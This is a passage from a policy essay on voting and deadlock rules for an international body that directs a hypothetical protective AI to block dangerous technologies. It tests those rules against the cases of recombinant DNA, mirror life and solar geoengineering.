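| Renewal by 60 votes | 60 | Ends |
| Renewal by 51 votes | 51 | Continues |
| Lifting by 60 votes | 41 | Continues |
| Lifting by 67 votes | 34 | Continues |
| Lifting by consensus, as with WTO reports | 1 | Continues |

The body can therefore choose a default somewhere between the two basic rules, but every row still gives a definite result for a 58 to 42 split.

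Letting a simple majority renew a block conflicts with the two-thirds requirement for listing, although it looks like the most neutral rule. If 51 members can renew a block as often as they like, they can in effect ban a technology permanently without the 67 votes needed to list it. Members who want a ban would stop proposing listings and rely on renewals. Raising the threshold after the first renewal would prevent this, but it would also end some blocks that most members support.

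### Stopping release but not research

A block that exempts contained tests still lets developers gather evidence for clearance. The MIRI draft restricts two categories of research. Scientists may do controlled research if the authorities can monitor it, but nobody may do, fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

Developers could abuse the exemption by describing ordinary business as research. A company might enrol 200,000 customers in a "trial" and sell them the blocked product. Limits on the number of sites and participants would help, but not much if the knowledge itself is dangerous, because a recipe can leak even from a monitored laboratory and the AI can't take it back.

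### Different defaults for different dangers

The body could instead vary the default according to how fast a technology could do harm and whether the AI could undo the technology's spread. The MIRI draft similarly sets different defaults for different kinds of computer hardware. Sales of AI chips between member states normally go ahead, while sales of chip-making machines need the Executive Council's consensus. Scher and colleagues explain that chips last only a few years, but a factory could supply a country with chips long after that country had left the treaty.

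For a protective AI, the defaults might look like this:

| | AI could recall the technology | AI could not recall it |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow harm** | Allow use and track every copy | Block release, allow contained research |
| **Fast harm** | Block for a limited time | Block until cleared |

Sorting technologies this way reduces the harm from wrongly blocking them, because the strictest default applies only where a wrong permission would be hardest to correct. It also gives developers a reason to make their products easier to recall, for example by building machines that stop working without a regularly renewed code.

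The members would then argue over which category a technology belongs in. Someone who wants a ban will say the harm is fast and permanent, and a developer will say it is slow and easy to reverse. Speed and reversibility are narrower questions than whether the technology is catastrophic, and experts can test some of the answers, for instance by checking whether a modified organism survives outdoors. But the experts may disagree, so the body also needs a default category.

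### Paying for a block

Compensation would reduce the losses that turn developers against the system. The US Constitution similarly requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and Scher and colleagues suggest taking chips with compensation as one way for the United States to bring AI chips under control. If the members who voted for a block had to pay, they would also have a reason not to block technologies casually or to hurt a rival.

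Too much compensation would discourage the developer from seeking clearance. Suppose a technique would earn $500 million over five years, and tests costing $50 million have a 60 per cent chance of clearing it. The tests are worth paying for only if the developer would get less than about $417 million in compensation while the technique stays blocked.

People could also invent alarming technologies to get paid for not using them. Repaying documented costs rather than expected profits would make that less attractive, though companies can inflate their costs too. If the supporters of a block have to pay the compensation, rich states can afford more caution than poor ones. Compensating the developer also doesn't help a patient who dies waiting for the treatment.

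### A limit on the number of blocks

A fixed limit on the number of provisional blocks would keep them from piling up. If the AI could enforce only 20 at once, the members would have to lift one before adding another, which would make them compare the dangers.

The weakness is that the places can run out. With 30 new suspicions a year and no decisions, 20 places would last eight months. A company with a dangerous product might plant suspicions about harmless ones until no places were left. Members could also fit more into each place by blocking whole classes of technology, much as American drug officials moved from banning named chemicals to banning a class of them.

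A softer limit would be safer. After 20 blocks, each new one could require a majority vote within a few days, rather than a request from a smaller group. The AI could then still stop an obvious danger, and people would gain less by planting suspicions.

### A panel to break ties

A tie-breaking panel would end deadlocks, but member states could leave every difficult decision to it, as European governments did with genetically modified crops. They would also fight over who sits on the panel, and a state that expected to lose could block all appointments, as the United States did at the WTO.

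Drawing the panel by lot for each case would make it harder to capture, but the outcome would then depend partly on who was drawn. If the pool is large and splits 58 to 42 in favour of a block, a panel of nine has about a 69 per cent chance of a majority for the block. In the other 31 per cent of cases, the technology goes ahead.

The panel would have less power to make policy if it could only choose between two complete proposals, one from each side. A side that asked for a total ban or total freedom would risk losing to a more moderate rival, so both would have a reason to offer terms such as licences or a short block. Each side would probably still shape its offer around what it knew of the panel's views, so the members should draw the panel's names only after both proposals are in.

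### A specimen clause

The clause below combines several of these devices. The numbers are only illustrations, and members could reasonably dispute every choice in it.

| Subject | Provision | What members could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The AI imposes a block when an independent panel finds a plausible route to catastrophe and 20 members ask for one. If the catastrophe could happen before the panel meets, the AI may act first, for seven days. | Twenty states could form a bloc against a rival. In urgent cases, the AI judges the danger itself. |
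| Scope | The block covers sale, release and use. Ten monitored laboratories may continue, unless one experiment could cause the catastrophe. No block covers tools for inspecting the AI or switching it off. | A laboratory could leak the method. Someone building a listed weapon could use the exempt tools. |
| Technologies the AI could recall in time | The block ends after 90 days unless 51 members renew it for six months. Each later renewal takes 60 votes. | The block can end although most members support it. |
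| Other technologies | The block continues until 51 members vote to lift it. | Fifty members can keep a ban that would need 67 votes as a listing. |
| Category | The panel decides whether the AI could recall the technology in time. If the panel ties, the answer is no. | The tie rule favours blocking. |
| Repeats | For a year after a block ends, a new one on the same technology takes 60 votes. | New evidence might persuade only 55 members. |
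| Payment | Members who vote for the block repay part of the developer's documented costs. | Poor states may not be able to afford a vote. |
| Number | Above 20 blocks, each new one also needs 51 votes within seven days. | Rivals could fill the first 20 places. |
| Appointments | If members can't agree on a panel within 60 days, the AI's independent record-keeper draws names by lot from an approved pool. | Whoever approves the pool influences every later case. |

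Suppose the body splits 58 to 42 for a block and nobody changes sides. If the panel finds that the AI could recall the technology in time, the block survives the vote after 90 days but falls two votes short at the next one, so it ends after about nine months. If the panel finds that the AI could not recall it, the block stays, because the 42 opponents need nine more votes to lift it. Governments and companies would therefore aim most of their lobbying at the panel and whoever approves the pool of names.

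## What would each rule do in three real cases?

People have argued about stopping recombinant DNA, mirror life and solar geoengineering before any of them had hurt anyone. None of these disputes involved a protective AI, so we can only guess how events would have gone under each deadlock rule. In these comparisons, the time-limited block lasts nine months, which is about how long the specimen clause keeps a block in force when 58 members support it and the AI could recall the technology.

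### Recombinant DNA and the seven-month pause

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to insert foreign genes into bacteria, which then copied them. The bacterium they used most, *Escherichia coli*, has strains that live in the human gut.

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al.) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into a form that could spread among bacteria, which might make cancer more common. The eleven signatories conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. They set no end date but asked for an international meeting early the next year.

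*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists universally observed the moratorium, though many disliked it. According to the magazine Distillations, James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the pause "a silly emotional response".

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, 21 of them from the press. Watson now wanted to end the pause without the strict rules being proposed. A group called Science for the People wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. Molecular biologists helped write the group's letter, but the conference never formally discussed it.

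On the last morning, the biologist Sydney Brenner suggested testing opinion on a short statement that the pause was over and work should proceed with safeguards. Nearly everyone agreed. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that only four or five people voted against the full statement at the end. They included Watson and Stanley Cohen, who protested that he had not seen the wording.

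Graded precautions replaced the pause. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene up to airlocks and showers. A few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes, remained prohibited. The day after the conference ended, a new committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted its provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

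NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, and within six months they clearly needed revising. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, admits that nobody had included a procedure for revising them (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). The rules stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years, through public hearings, lawsuits and a dozen bills in Congress. The revised version took effect in January 1979.

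After that the rules loosened quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) records that NIH relaxed some requirements in January 1980 for the laboratory strain used in about 80 per cent of studies, and exempted work with that strain in July 1981. Some scientists wanted to make the guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them binding on institutions that took NIH money. According to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), most of these experiments were unregulated by 1995, and nobody had documented any harm to public health from the technology.

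### Would the pause have ended if it had needed a vote?

In February 1975 it almost certainly would have. Five of the 134 non-press participants, less than 4 per cent, voted against, so a two-thirds rule would have made no difference.

But these voters had unusual reasons to agree. Many of them wanted to do the experiments. Lawyers had told them that government would step in, and Berg thinks they preferred a compromise to having others write the rules. They could also choose graded containment, while a body that could only grant or refuse clearance might have split. Not everyone would have chosen them as judges. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff later saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest in NIH both funding and regulating the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

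A more representative body, voting two years later, might well have deadlocked. By 1977 several towns had held hearings on whether to allow the research, and one proposal in Congress would have halted it completely until a risk assessment was finished. The frozen guidelines are probably the best evidence of how long a deadlock would have lasted. Relaxing them required no supermajority, and the scientists on the NIH committee wanted to do it, but the change still took until 1979. If the deferred experiments had been completely blocked until then, the block would have lasted about four and a half years instead of seven months.

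Such a block would also have held back the research that showed the fears to be exaggerated. In his memoir, Fredrickson says that even the milder Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to find out how large the risks were. In 1977 opponents sued to stop a planned NIH study to measure the risk. They lost, but under presumptive prohibition 34 members could have stopped the study without a lawsuit, unless the block exempted contained tests.

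Scientists could also have abandoned the real pause. Fredrickson writes that the voluntary agreements were already weakening by 1976, which was one reason he hurried to issue guidelines. An AI that enforced the pause perfectly would have removed that reason to hurry.

Under presumptive permission, the AI would have done nothing in 1974, and events might have gone much as they did. The rule restrains only the AI, so researchers could still have paused their work and funders could still have attached conditions to their money. Both methods worked because relatively few laboratories could do the experiments and most of them depended on public grants. They would work much less well for a technique that anyone could use at home.

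A nine-month block starting with the letter would have run until late April 1975, two months after Asilomar. That timing would have been close to ideal, partly by luck, because the scientists had already planned a meeting and opposition had not yet organised. The specimen clause would have been stricter, continuing the block until 51 members voted to lift it, because nobody could retrieve a bacterium that had escaped and spread.

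### Mirror life and the warning of 2024

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses left-handed building blocks for its proteins and right-handed ones for its DNA. A mirror organism, which nobody has made yet, would reverse both.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They thought the capability was at least a decade away and would require large investments. Immune systems and natural predators recognise other organisms partly by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists worried that a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without meeting the usual defences. They could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including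 humans.

Most of them had started out sceptical, and some had once hoped to build such an organism. They now say nobody should create one, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Like presumptive prohibition, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed.

Objections have mostly concerned how bad the danger is. British scientific advisers noted that a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that the bacterium would also start with fewer usable nutrients. Nobody has observed such an organism, so all of these predictions are uncertain, including the alarming ones. But that uncertainty is not a reason to build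 one, and Adamala and colleagues found few benefits that scientists could not get in other ways.

Support for the warning has grown since. John Glass, one of the 38, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, though Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, says that preventing it is proving difficult. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned that mirror cells able to copy themselves could, in some scenarios, spread past natural barriers with potentially catastrophic results. The World Health Organization estimates that the capability is at least about ten years away. In July the research institute RAND proposed a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life anywhere, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the subject. kz24.news reports the UN, WHO, RAND and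 Singapore developments. None of these warnings, estimates or proposals binds a government.

### Where would a block on mirror life begin?

If Glass is right, a proposal to list the creation of mirror organisms could win 67 votes, and the deadlock rule would not apply. Members are more likely to split over single mirror-image molecules. These can't reproduce, and they break down slowly in the body, which could make them useful as long-lasting medicines. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on work with these molecules, but they would stop people from making certain components that come close to a complete organism, and they would consider monitoring some purchases. The Straits Times likewise calls for screening orders without restricting useful mirror molecules.

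A listing body could therefore agree on the organism but deadlock on the components. Under presumptive permission, the AI would then allow all the chemistry and step in only when someone tried to make the organism itself. That would be reckless for human regulators, who can't watch every laboratory and so need to draw the line well short of the danger. An AI with worldwide surveillance needs a smaller margin and could let more drug research continue. It would still need some margin, because Adamala and colleagues doubt that any countermeasure could reverse the spread of mirror bacteria, and the AI would have to succeed every time.

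Presumptive prohibition creates the opposite problem. Almost any advance in mirror chemistry could count as a step towards a mirror organism, so a loose trigger would let 34 members keep medicines off the market. A panel could prevent some of this by asking whether the suspected work leads directly to something that can reproduce, but its answers would change as methods improved. For that reason, Adamala and colleagues want regular reviews of any restrictions, and each review could produce a new deadlock.

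A nine-month block would have been almost useless. Starting in December 2024, it would have ended in September 2025 without stopping anybody, because nobody was able to make the organism. Extending the block to ten years would take about 20 renewals under the specimen clause's timetable. Members who had renewed it 19 times with nothing happening might well let it lapse just as the danger became real. It would make more sense to list the organism now, or to start counting the nine months when someone comes close to making it.

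The members would also learn only part of what they need to know by waiting. Scientists can study how immune systems react to mirror molecules without building an organism, but a full test would require building one. There are also political reasons to vote early. Berg believes the recombinant DNA dispute was settled before "an entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition developed", and mirror life doesn't yet have an industry to defend it.

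### Solar geoengineering and two failed resolutions

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. The world cooled by about half a degree for a year or so after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. The technique would not remove carbon dioxide, and it could change rainfall in ways that hurt some regions. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them.

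The UN Environment Assembly, to which every UN member belongs, normally decides by consensus. In March 2019 Switzerland and about ten other countries proposed that the assembly commission an assessment of geoengineering. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition, and Switzerland withdrew the draft. In February 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group on solar geoengineering alone. African states and several others feared that such a group would make the technology look acceptable, and they wanted language against using it. The United States and Saudi Arabia were again among those resisting the text. Switzerland withdrew that draft too.

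Neither draft would have allowed or banned anything, yet the governments could not agree even to ask for a report. Those that wanted a ban and those that wanted no new rules could both accept having no resolution, so few defended the compromise. A listing body could deadlock in the same way, with members blocking the research that might end their disagreement.

In 2010, parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to hold off on climate geoengineering, apart from small studies, until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, and they reaffirmed this in late 2024. The request isn't binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. In practice, the world is close to presumptive permission. An American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 without asking the Mexican government, which announced in January 2023 that it would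 prohibit such experiments.

The proposed remedies conflict as well. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues called for a non-use agreement, under which governments would not fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy it. They argue that no fair system could govern control of the global temperature and that the prospect of such control weakens efforts to cut emissions. In 2023 more than 60 scientists published an open letter supporting research, though not deployment, because governments may one day have to decide whether to use the technology and will need to know its effects. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for a research programme that includes small outdoor experiments.

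### Two precautionary answers to one technology

Someone who fears a disrupted monsoon or a war over the weather can call a block precautionary, but someone who fears runaway warming can call permission precautionary, because a block might take away the only fast way to cool the planet. Daniel Steel's test requires that a remedy not plausibly cause a catastrophe itself. It could rule out a complete block if the fear of runaway warming is realistic, but it could equally rule out deployment as a remedy for warming.

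The dispute is easier to manage if the body separates deployment from research. Suppose the technology needs ten more years of research and then five years to build the aircraft. A five-year block on deployment that starts today would not delay first use, because nobody could deploy within five years anyway. A five-year block on research would push the first possible use from year 15 to year 20. Presumptive prohibition with an exemption for contained research would therefore keep most of the protection available, although small outdoor tests would need a separate exemption. Supporters of a non-use agreement would still object, because they think research makes deployment more likely.

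Presumptive permission has an unusual weakness here because solar geoengineering becomes more dangerous to stop the longer people use it. In the first year of spraying, the AI could ground the aircraft, and the particles would soon be gone. After 30 years of heavy use, stopping suddenly would let the warming masked by the particles return within a few years, probably faster than people and ecosystems could adapt. If the members finally listed the technology then, enforcing the ban immediately would cause a disaster, so any listing would need a slow phase-out. Under the specimen clause, a panel judges whether the AI could recall a technology in time, and its answer for solar geoengineering would change from yes to no as use continued.

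A nine-month block would achieve little while nobody is ready to deploy. If a government had aircraft on the runway, nine months would give other governments time to negotiate, but judging by the Assembly's record, they might spend it disagreeing.

### Outcomes under the three rules

| Case | Presumptive permission | Presumptive prohibition | Nine-month block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | AI stands aside; scientists probably still pause voluntarily | Deferred experiments blocked until a clearance vote, for months or for years | Block ends about two months after Asilomar |
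| Mirror life, 2024 | Organism stays legal unless 67 members list it, which looks likely; nearby chemistry stays free | Organism blocked; some useful chemistry may be caught too | Block ends years before anyone could make the organism |
| Solar geoengineering, 2024 | Any capable state may deploy, and a late ban becomes dangerous | Deployment blocked; the cost depends on whether research continues | Little effect unless someone is ready to deploy |

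Of the three cases, only recombinant DNA has a known outcome. Permission looks best there, and a long block looks wasteful, because the experiments turned out to be safe, which nobody could have known in 1974. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the caution was prudent given what scientists knew, and that it set research back by two or three years at most. If one of the deferred experiments had started an epidemic, people would now cite the case as proof that the scientists should have waited longer. The seven-month pause is easier to defend without hindsight, because it delayed the work only briefly and gave the scientists time to agree on precautions.

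If mirror life were successfully blocked, nobody would be able to check whether the warning about it was right. Solar geoengineering presents a similar problem, because people will see what happens either with it or without it, and will have to guess what would have happened otherwise.
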